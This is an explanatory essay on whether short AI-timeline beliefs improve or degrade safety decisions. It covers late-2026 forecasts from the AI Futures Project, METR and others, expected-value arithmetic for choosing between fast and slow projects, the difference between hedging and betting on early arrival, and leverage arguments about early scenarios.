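# Does believing that AI timelines are short improve or degrade safety decisions?

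## What would it mean for a belief about timing to improve a safety decision?

AI timelines are a person's beliefs about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or effect. The researchers, funders, companies and governments who try to reduce harm from AI all hold such beliefs, even if they never write them down, because nearly every choice they make depends on an assumption about how much time remains. A university that opens a five-year doctoral programme in AI safety assumes its graduates will arrive in time to be useful. A company that puts off a security upgrade assumes it will have nothing worth stealing until the upgrade is finished. People have short timelines for a milestone if they think there is a large probability of reaching it within about the next five years, and in late 2026 many prominent forecasters have short timelines for at least some milestones.

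A safety decision is a choice someone makes to reduce harm from AI. A forecast that little time remains can be right, and can justify drastic action, while the people who believe it still make bad safety decisions. Evaluating the belief therefore means asking separately whether it is true, what it would justify if it were true, and how it affects the people who hold it.

### The milestone behind the date

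A forecast date means little unless the forecaster names the event. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that people may mean by "timelines", including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, the point after which human decisions no longer change the course of events, and human extinction.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group known for its scenario AI 2027, uses narrower definitions. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good at research that the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is the group's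 definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress.

These events may be years apart. In July 2026 forecasters on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, expected the first "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and the first "general" AI in November 2030. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) gives one reason for such gaps. Programming is only part of AI research, and it takes up a shrinking share of the staff's time as AI does more of it. Long, messy research tasks could be automated many years later than programming. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that getting from superhuman AI research to TED-AI may also depend on things outside AI research,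 such as collecting data in other fields. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research may therefore be of little help in predicting when TED-AI will arrive. A company that fears sabotage by its own research agents needs a date for automated research, while a ministry preparing for mass unemployment needs a date for something much broader.

The meaning of a forecast date also depends on which statistic it reports and what conditions it assumes. A median is the date by which the forecaster sees a 50 per cent chance that the event has happened, and it often falls later than the most likely year. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with its newer medians as though they measured the same thing. Since August 2026, the group has forecast what will happen if development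 goes as fast as is technically feasible. This matters to officials deciding whether to slow AI down, because such a forecast leaves out the effect of a deliberate slowdown.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Forecasts have changed direction repeatedly in two years. They shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They then lengthened. Wiblin (2026) explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that skill at mathematics and code did not carry over to messy tasks such as booking a flight, and that much of the models' improvement seemed to come from giving them more time to think, which is expensive. Over the year, the Metaculus forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation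 of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

Then the direction changed again. New coding agents proved far more useful than most people had expected, and in April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought its dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI show the whole movement:

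| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI | Lifland's median for TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about 1.5 years sooner | about 1.5 years sooner |

Even this small table is uneven. Kokotajlo's median got later in early 2025, while the mood around him was running the other way.

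The August update changed little. The large shift came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to the company, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from these figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent,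 provided nobody deliberately slows development.

Others read the same evidence similarly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything, within a year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Mowshowitz gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a probability of somewhat under 50 per cent. The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle of AI improving AI) will yield AI better than any human expert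 before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

The recent record favours the people who expected fast progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters and the general public most of all. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But the models behind the forecast dates are fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing a single parameter in the AI Futures Model could shift the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders who changed their forecasts in November relied largely on METR's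 judgement. A forecast is best given as a probability distribution over years, and the philosopher Toby Ord has argued for a broad one.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

The quality of a decision is how well it fits the aims and evidence available when it was made, regardless of how it turned out. For example, a harbour master might keep a ferry in port because the forecast gives a 40 per cent chance of a dangerous storm. If the storm then passes to the south and a cargo of fish spoils on the quay, the outcome is bad, but her decision was still good. Sending the ferry out would have been a poor decision even if it had met calm water.

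The distinction matters more for AI than for ferries. A harbour master makes hundreds of such calls, and over the years her results will show whether she judges well. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, and one result reveals very little about the judgement behind it. A funder who committed to a four-year research programme in January 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was December 2030, did not decide badly merely because forecasts shortened in November. Mowshowitz's criticism is of the right kind because it concerns how people used the evidence they had. He argues that many of those who shortened their timelines in November should have done so months earlier, because the companies had already been describing their internal pace.

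A belief about timing improves a decision when it leads to a choice that better fits the aims and the evidence. Often a change in the belief doesn't change the choice. Suppose a funder has one grant to make. A quick project, such as testing current models for dangerous behaviour, will do 6 units of good if AI arrives soon and 2 if it arrives late. A slow project, such as training new researchers, will do no good if AI arrives soon and 5 units if it arrives late. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the expected good is 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for the quick project and 5(1 − *p*) for the slow one, so the quick project is better when *p* exceeds one third. If the funder moves from 20 to 50 per cent, she should switch to the quick project, and the new belief has improved her decision if the evidence favours the higher figure. If she moves from 50 to 65 per cent, she should still choose the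 quick project.

This explains how Kokotajlo and Erdil could disagree about the odds and still agree that society needs a workable plan in either case. Both their estimates are far above the point at which preparation becomes worthwhile. But they would make different decisions about the grant in the example.

The possible mismatches between forecast and world look like this:

| | AI arrives soon | AI arrives late |
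|---|---|---|
| **The decider acted on a short forecast** | The work fits the time available | Characteristic error: abandoning slow work that would have had time to pay off |
| **The decider acted on a long forecast** | Characteristic error: relying on slow work that is still unfinished when AI arrives | The work fits the time available |

Mowshowitz asks for a plan that works whether timelines are short or long. In his view, a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it stakes everything on 2027 and has no fallback if events take longer. If someone's plan turns out not to fit the actual timeline, that doesn't prove they chose badly.

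### From belief to decision

In the grant example, a belief serves only as information for planning. A forecast used this way helps someone choose between projects with different completion dates, and its precision matters only where it would change the choice. A forecaster from the AI Futures Project (2026) made this point to a reader who worried that its members' forecasts were not converging. He replied that if one person's median were a day away and another's ten days away, the two would have very similar reasons for action.

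A belief can also produce felt urgency in the person who holds it, a sense that they must act soon whether or not time is limited. Time pressure is a real limit that leaves a person less time to decide than they would otherwise take. People often have one without the other. A researcher who expects automated AI research in 2027 may have three weeks to choose her next project, as long as she would ever have taken, and still feel that she has to choose this afternoon. An official may have to vote tomorrow on a bill he has not read and feel no alarm.

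The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues shows how urgency can affect a piece of work. They opened by saying that they wanted to publish quickly "given the urgency of the topic", and that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. This may well have been the right decision, since a warning about 2027 loses value every month, and they asked readers for corrections. Yet the post was prompted by an observation to which their own model had assigned a very low probability. That would normally be a reason to check for longer, and they described their analysis of what had gone wrong as highly preliminary.

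Finally, voicing a forecast changes what other people believe and do. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, writes that Christiano's interview helped shorten his own timelines, which were already getting shorter. In 2024, Lifland moved his median from 2038 to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to spending time among people with shorter timelines. When forecasters listen to one another and read the same METR report, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters would be.

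People also act on the forecasts they hear, and the forecaster does not control how. Christiano used his forecast to argue that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. A rival company might take the same forecast as a reason to hurry. Mowshowitz observes that timelines would become longer if governments or companies did slow down, so a forecast that persuaded them to do so could later look wrong.

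For these reasons, even a true belief can make decisions worse. Suppose that companies automate AI research in 2028, and that the head of a safety team correctly predicted this in 2026. The belief gives her useful information, and she drops a project that would not have finished until 2031. But she also feels rushed and skips the review that would have exposed a flaw in the replacement project, and her public warning leads a competitor to cut its own testing to keep up. She might have done less harm with a less accurate forecast. A false belief can also improve decisions. A manager who wrongly expects AI next year may finally fix security holes that needed fixing on any timeline.

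### What evidence would answer the question

The direct test would be an experiment. Researchers would give people who make safety decisions the same case files and randomly assign each person a forecast that automated AI research is likely by either 2028 or 2040. Judges would then score the choices. They would need to know which forecast a person read to judge whether the choice fits it, because a grant that suits 2028 may be a mistake for 2040. They could score other things without knowing the forecast, such as whether the person noticed an error planted in the file or compared more than one option. Researchers could separate the effect of information from that of felt urgency by giving extra groups the same date in calm or alarming language. Other groups could decide after hearing their colleagues' forecasts, which would measure the effect of voicing them.

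Other evidence is indirect. Laboratory studies of time pressure mostly use other tasks, and the records of climate and pandemic policy concern other threats. Evidence from the AI field is more relevant, but people there weren't randomly assigned their beliefs about timelines. Lifland recalls that in 2021 he generally assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines, or selected for them. If those people also differ from their colleagues in temperament or training, comparing the two groups' decisions won't isolate the effect of the belief. The changes in forecasts during 2025 and 2026 are more promising, since the same people held quite different forecasts within a few months. But the news that changed their forecasts, such as faster progress inside Anthropic, also changed the situation they faced, so either the new forecast or the new situation could explain a change in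 their decisions.

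## How should a forecast of AI's arrival enter a plan?

Judging whether a belief about timing has improved someone's decision requires a standard for using a forecast well. Under the standard from decision theory, the planner weights the good that each option would do at every possible arrival date by the probability of that date, adds up the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. The grant example did this for just two cases, early and late. In practice, people often simplify the process by picking one date from the forecast, usually the median, and asking what would be best if AI arrived exactly then.

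Planning around a single date does no harm when the date is nearly certain, as it is for an eclipse. Forecasts of AI's arrival are far less precise, and a plan that suits the median forecast year may suit few other years.

### Why the range should be wide

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay from Forethought, Toby Ord argues for planning over the whole range of possible arrival dates. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the transition to advanced AI could go well. Ord thinks most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. A broad timeline is a distribution that gives real probability both to next year and to dates several decades away.

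His first argument starts from disagreement among experts. They have all shortened their forecasts over the years, so they are clearly responding to evidence, yet they still disagree widely. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to believe that people whose forecasts fall outside it are very unlikely to have the better view. But when two equally well-informed people disagree, each has the better view about half the time. Many of the people who disagree with a forecaster also know things the forecaster doesn't. Economists, for example, have studied earlier waves of automation.

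Ord's second argument is that the forecasters' own distributions are already wide. Kokotajlo has some of the best-known short timelines, yet his distribution for TED-AI was very wide when Ord wrote. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 per cent chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 per cent interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential term, with 28 per cent falling in the current term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have had a 65 per cent chance of preparing for the wrong one.

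Ord's own distribution is wider still, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that doubles the rate of progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. He chose this threshold as a deadline because a plan that would produce results only afterwards is likely to suffer serious disruption.

Some of Ord's evidence is out of date. He cites surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023, and a 2023 comparison of leading forecasts by the research group Epoch AI, in which every 80 per cent interval was at least 50 years wide. All of these predate reasoning models and useful coding agents. Kokotajlo's interval had also narrowed by July, when the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours interviewed Ord. By Ord's reading, Kokotajlo now gave a 10 per cent chance of arrival within nine months, a 50 per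 cent chance within about four years and a 90 per cent chance within 14 years. The late end of the interval had moved from beyond 2050 to 2040, but it was still almost 20 times as far away as the early end.

The argument from disagreement also depends on treating the experts as equals. Todd's scoring of recent forecasts is a reason to give more weight to people who expected fast progress, though 18 months of results can't settle who is right about 2035. Wiblin, who conducted the interview, worried that the late part of the distributions from AI Futures Project members might be little more than an allowance for being wrong, because the group has spent much more time modelling fast progress than slow progress.

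It is still worth allowing for unknown errors in a forecast. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's model gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. The forecaster Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered these figures to 60 and 80 per cent, partly to allow for errors that nobody had yet identified.

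A planner who can't tell which expert is right can average their probabilities. Erdil gives a 20 per cent chance that AI will be better than any human expert before 2029. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50 per cent, the average is 35 per cent. She can give one of them more weight if she has reason to trust him more.

### A fast project and a slow one

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two projects. The fast one yields 10 units of good whenever AI arrives. The slow one yields 30, but nothing if AI arrives within five years. Let *p* be the probability that AI arrives within five years. The slow project's expected yield is 30(1 − *p*), so it is the better choice as long as *p* is below two thirds. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20 per cent. At that probability, the slow project's expected yield is 24, compared with 10 for the fast one. Even at *p* = 0.5,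 the slow project's expected yield is 15.

Suppose the researcher's median is four years, and she plans as if AI will arrive in exactly four years. The slow project would be unfinished by then, so she scores it at zero and picks the fast one. But with a median of four years, *p* could be only a little above 0.5, in which case the slow project is better. Her mistake is in how she turned the forecast into a plan, and the forecast itself may be sound.

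Suppose success is worth *k* times as much when AI arrives early, perhaps because the world is less prepared. The slow project gains nothing from this, because it never produces results in time in those cases. The fast project now yields 10(*pk* + 1 − *p*), which is more than the slow project yields whenever *k* is greater than 2(1 − *p*)/*p*.

| Probability of arrival within five years | Expected yield of the slow project | Yield of the fast project if *k* = 1 | The fast project wins if *k* is above |
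|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.35 | 19.5 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 10 | 1.3 |

Two people who agree about *k* can therefore make opposite choices. If both think early success matters four times as much, the one with *p* = 0.5 should choose the fast project and the one with *p* = 0.2 the slow one. They could also agree about *p* and differ about *k*, which compares how much good the same effort does (its leverage) for the two arrival times. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats leverage and probability as separate inputs for this reason. The size of *k* is also in dispute.

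A single date can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose a planner's median is six years, but she gives a 45 per cent chance of arrival within five and thinks success matters four times as much if AI arrives that early. If she plans only for six years, she expects the slow project to finish in time and scores it at 30, against 10 for the fast one. Over her whole distribution, the fast project scores 23.5 and the slow one 16.5.

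Ord faced this kind of choice when deciding whether to write another book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have real impact, including planning, finding a publisher, writing, publication and the time readers need to absorb it. For a while he thought there was no longer enough time, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. With a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first and he regrets writing the book, its expected value is still 80 per cent of what it would otherwise be.

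Toby Ord had similar doubts before writing *The Precipice*, his earlier book on existential risk, but it came out in time to have an effect. A better argument for starting, which he could have made beforehand, is that a large and probable benefit can justify a substantial chance of being too late.

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord argues that people confuse this anticipated regret with having made a bad decision. A five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value because AI could arrive first, but if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative, it is still much better. Ord's examples are Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that more than 10,000 people have since joined, and the field of AI governance, which barely existed ten years ago. He chose both after they had succeeded, so someone deciding whether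 to found an organisation needs an estimate that also counts the ones that failed.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines would take five to ten years to pay off, there is about a half chance that timelines should make her switch to something faster. His figures date from before November. Someone who accepts the top of Lifland and colleagues' latest range gives a 65 per cent chance of TED-AI before 2028. If she treats TED-AI as her deadline and expects no slowdown, her probability that it arrives within the next five years is very likely above two thirds, and she should choose the fast project even without a multiplier.

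### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real projects seldom produce all their value at once. A doctoral student may publish something useful in her second year, and a new organisation may do good work long before it reaches its full size. Suppose that 6 of the slow project's 30 units come early enough to count no matter when AI arrives. Its expected yield is then 6 + 24(1 − *p*), which is higher than the fast project's as long as *p* is below five sixths.

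The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, thinks people often overlook these early returns. *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) says some of them act as though work will count only if they finish it by the median date. They give up projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse. This is one campaigner's impression, and it comes with a recommendation to work on things like the pause campaign, whose value depends less on the date. But the two-project example does leave out the months lost to searching.

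The fast project may also be worth more than 10. AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so the same direct work may achieve more if done today, whatever the arrival date. In his Forethought essay, Ord says this advantage sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

The slow project's 30 units are also uncertain because the world may change before transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the United States will probably have the same president, and the same companies will probably lead in AI. By 2035, a stock market crash may have removed some of those companies, American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and voters facing mass unemployment may want strict regulation. A treaty that looks hopeless today might then be possible, and years spent winning one administration's trust might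 turn out to be useless. Ord infers that people who take late arrival seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now.

A planner who starts a five-year project now can abandon it after one year if forecasts shorten. Waiting a year to start would delay the payoff by a year. A slow project with useful stopping points therefore has option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The planner should be more careful about starting a project that can't stop early, because it has less option value.

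Finally, *p* has to be the right probability. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so a planner may have to adjust them before using them.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that for many purposes a planner needs to know when AI will actually exist. His example is a researcher deciding whether to improve current methods of alignment, which try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, or to look for a fundamentally different method with stronger guarantees. If governments delay transformative AI until after 2035, she has time to look for the new method. Wiblin replied that the date when AI becomes feasible matters too, because countries would need to agree by then on whether to go ahead. The actual date suits the researcher's decision, and the feasible date suits the decision countries must make together.

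The adjustment can be large enough to matter. Suppose the chance of arrival within five years is 50 per cent at full speed, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out arrival in that time. Then *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the expected yield of the slow project rises from 15 to 18.

### Hedging and betting

So far we have considered one person choosing between two projects. A funder or a government can pay for many at once and can also hedge. Hedging means giving a scenario more effort than its probability alone would warrant, because being unprepared for it would be harmful. Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, since that is when the world would be least prepared. He distinguishes this from betting on early arrival, which means acting as though it will happen.

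A simple model shows the difference between hedging and betting on early arrival. A funder divides a budget between work that helps only if AI arrives early and work that helps only if it arrives late. Each doubling of the money spent on either kind adds a fixed amount of good, so returns diminish. The best share for the early work is then *pk*/(*pk* + 1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of early arrival and *k* is how many times more success matters if AI arrives early. With a 20 per cent chance of early arrival, the share is 20 per cent if success matters equally in both cases, and 43 per cent if it matters three times as much in the early one. The larger share is a strong hedge, because more than half the budget still goes to work for a late arrival. Putting everything into the early work would be a bet. Real returns won't follow the doubling rule exactly, but the first grant in a neglected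 area is usually worth more than the fiftieth in a crowded one.

Ord thinks that governments, civil society and academics hedge far too little against AI arriving early. He suspects that people already working on AI safety are starting to bet on early arrival rather than hedge against it, but he isn't sure, because the full range of their work is hard to see. His main evidence is that he hears many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones, which is weak evidence of where money and people go. In the interview, he complained about claims that everybody should do only work that produces results within a year. Wiblin had never heard anyone go quite that far, and suggested that people might be exaggerating out of exasperation at how little the rest of society was doing. Ord said he interpreted some of the statements that way too, and that governments' neglect of early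 arrival was the larger mistake.

Ord expects officials to misuse a broad forecast. A minister who hears that experts find a wide range of dates credible may decide that he is free to believe whichever one he likes. Ord compares him to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year. The volcano will probably not erupt that year, but the mayor would be irresponsible to carry on as if that were certain. He needs an evacuation plan in case it does. He should also start on earthworks to divert the lava, which would take too long to help with an early eruption but could help if he has ten years.

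Another minister may decide to wait until the experts agree. Ord thinks they are unlikely to agree until the events are happening, when only crude, hurried measures will be available. METR's November assessment of Anthropic is a partial counterexample, because it moved some forecasts a long way while there was still time to act. But it came without warning, and a government that had made no preparations would have had little to speed up.

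### Planning around one date

The most persuasive argument for planning around a single date is practical. Siméon Campos, who works on AI governance, argued soon after the release of ChatGPT that planning for the whole distribution of possible arrival dates is too demanding for individuals and many organisations. He thought they would do better to aim to solve their part of the problem by a particular year. They could then design their work for the world they expect that year, including which companies will be leading and whether governments will be involved. He accepted that large funders should keep the full distribution in mind. Although his own timelines were fairly short, he wanted funders to hedge against late arrival, for example by supporting AI safety work in China.

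He is right that planning for several arrival dates takes a lot of work. Calculating an expected value takes a minute, but working out how a research programme would fare if AI arrived in 2028, 2033 or 2045 could take months, and a team of four can't pursue three strategies at once. A shared date also helps the team decide what to leave out. A large funder, however, can use one such analysis for hundreds of grants and support different teams for different dates.

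Ord's position is close to this. Wiblin summarises it as specialisation across a portfolio, in which different people work on different periods and together cover every plausible one. Someone well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to reach a senior government post within ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

If each team independently plans around the median forecast, they all prepare for the same few years and leave the rest uncovered. A team should choose its date based on what it is good at and what others are already doing, so somebody has to keep track of what all the teams are preparing for. Ord is unsure whether the safety community is hedging or betting, which suggests that nobody is doing this very well.

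Planning around a single date can also encourage rash choices. Campos gave the example of an important organisation that doesn't exist yet, whose would-be founders are good but not ideal. If there is plenty of time, a funder should probably wait a couple of years for better founders. If AI will arrive before 2030, waiting may mean that the organisation never does anything useful, and Campos thought funders were generally too cautious about such cases. But if AI arrives late, a weak organisation could do lasting harm by using up goodwill or discouraging a stronger team from starting. A funder who is certain of an early date will ignore that harm, but one who gives early arrival a 50 per cent chance has to give it half weight, and may still decide to fund the founders.

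### Naming a year in public

A working deadline inside a team does little harm if it turns out to be wrong, but a public date is riskier. Ord warns that most people treat a named year as the point after which they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened, rather than as a median. If the year passes without the event, they may dismiss the forecasters and their wider community as discredited. Campaigns that set climate deadlines run the same risk.

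Ord expected some of this to happen to AI 2027 in 2027, but it began earlier. Kokotajlo's median had already moved past 2027 by the time the scenario came out, and he and his colleagues said repeatedly that they were uncertain. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project still had to correct articles in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* that implied it had been confident about 2027. Several newspapers also presented the default output of its new model as Kokotajlo's view, when the settings were Lifland's. A reader who took the January headlines as a sign that the danger was receding would have been misled, since the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in April.

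Ord thinks "we don't know" is a better short summary of Kokotajlo's distribution than "four years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five years. But "we don't know" is also what a minister who would rather do nothing wants to hear. A forecaster can avoid both problems by giving two probabilities. Ord's would be a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years and an even chance by 2038. The minister needs an emergency plan now because of the first, and should also start on work that will take a decade because of the second.

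## Do early-arrival scenarios deserve extra weight?

The choice between a fast project and a slow one depends partly on leverage, which is how much good the same effort would do under different arrival dates. If a year of a researcher's work would reduce the risk of catastrophe ten times as much with AI arriving in 2028 as in 2045, a 5 per cent chance of 2028 should count as much in her plans as a 50 per cent chance of 2045.

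Forecasters have worked much harder on the probabilities than on leverage. Even so, many people in AI safety give early scenarios extra weight because they believe leverage is higher in them. Their arguments are good for some kinds of work, but for others leverage is probably higher if AI arrives later.

### Early attempts at a calculation

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a formal argument for extra weight on early AI. He compared a "soon" problem, in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with a "later" problem, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He assumed that nobody knows how hard either problem is, so that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of success. One extra unit of work then adds less when other people will do a lot. The value of soon work divided by the value of later work is the product of three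 ratios:

*p*(soon)/*p*(later) × *n*(soon)/*n*(later) × *r*(later)/*r*(soon)

Here *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total work done on it before the deadline. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates that the soon problem was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these ratios gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work would do about three times as much good on the soon problem.

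That calculation assumes today's work doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that making a field some percentage larger now keeps it that percentage larger as it grows. A day's work then does more for a field that has had little work so far. The later problem had already received three times as much work as the sooner one, so the ratio became 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which made work on the later problem about 1.5 times as valuable.

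He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. The estimates were also rough. If we keep the 0.22 but use his colleagues' lowest answers for the other two ratios, the 3.3 falls to 0.15. With their highest answers, it rises to about 20. The figures don't apply to today's dispute, since 2027 and 2035 would both have counted as "soon" in 2015, but people still argue about the same ratios.

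In 2014 Ord drew a different lesson in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. He argued that people are nearsighted about time, so someone who works on a distant risk may choose the wrong risk or the wrong part of it. Specific research done early might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Recruiting people and setting a better direction might be worth ten times as much if done early. He therefore recommended more of that work over the following decade and more specific research afterwards. He relied on a survey whose median date for human-level AI was 2040. For someone who now expects 2028, the same reasoning favours specific research today.

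### The case for early scenarios

In a comment on Ord's Forethought essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Part of his reason was their probability. He gave about a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. The rest of his argument was about leverage.

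Early scenarios are more neglected. If AI arrives in 2028, most of the people who will ever work on making it safe are already doing so, and each accounts for a large share of the total work. By 2040, governments and many more researchers may have joined them. But the size of this advantage depends on which scenarios other people are working on now. In Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model, work on the early scenario no longer has an advantage if the later problem will receive only three times as much work rather than ten times.

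An early scenario is also easier to plan for, because less will have changed. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, points out that if AI arrives after a long slump, and by some method other than today's language models, it is hard to know what to do about it now. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and used to run the funder Open Philanthropy, told Wiblin that AI safety once consisted mostly of theorising and trying to get people to care, but now has plenty of well-defined projects. He listed 39 he would like to see. Such projects are likely to be most useful if the dangerous systems resemble the ones researchers can study today.

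Greenblatt's remaining point about leverage is that early arrival is riskier, and most efforts achieve more where the risk is higher. (He also expects people to think better about near events than distant ones, which is a question for psychology.) Delaney calls a version of this argument "firefighting". Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI arrives early, and that the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, is 30 per cent if it does and 5 per cent if it arrives late. The early scenario then contributes 9 percentage points of risk and the late one 3.5, so almost three quarters of the total 12.5 per cent risk comes from early arrival.

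But people cannot always do much about a large risk. Delaney also lists the opposite argument, "playing to your outs", which says that a person who thinks disaster is nearly certain if AI arrives early should work on the scenarios where there is still a chance. Both arguments fit a logistic model of success, in which the effect of a small effort is proportional to *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance of takeover. Effort therefore achieves most when *q* is 50 per cent. If the risk is 30 per cent with early arrival and 5 per cent with late arrival, the same effort reduces risk 4.4 times as much in the early scenario. If the risks are 99 per cent early and 60 per cent late, it reduces risk 24 times as much in the late one. Two people can therefore agree that early arrival is more dangerous and still disagree about which scenario deserves more work.

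The weight a person gives to leverage can change a plan completely. The blogger tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, argues that planners should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since many will come after the milestones that forecasters track. Greenblatt endorsed rough figures for this, and tlevin multiplied them by guesses at leverage:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage weight | Share after weighting |
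|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Someone choosing in 2026 whether to spend two years on a master's degree in public policy should take the degree if the shares are unweighted, at least with tlevin's assumptions about how much it would help, but should start work immediately if they are weighted. The weights come from a 2024 survey inside a funding organisation that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin accepts that they may be totally wrong.

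### Whether a planner can switch later

If AI arrives later than someone prepared for, they have time to make a new plan, which they wouldn't have if it arrived earlier. Delaney counts this as option value in favour of early scenarios. Greenblatt makes a related claim, that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. This is often true. For example, a team that spends 2027 testing models for deception will still have its skills and contacts in 2032.

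The argument fails for serial work, where each step must wait for the one before it and adding people doesn't save much time. Delaney makes this exception himself, citing community building. Another example is an international system for inspecting data centres. Countries must agree on what to measure, then engineers must build the instruments, inspectors must test them, and parliaments must ratify a treaty. If each stage takes three years and AI arrives in 15, a group that starts today finishes three years before AI arrives, but one that first spends five years on short-term projects finishes two years too late.

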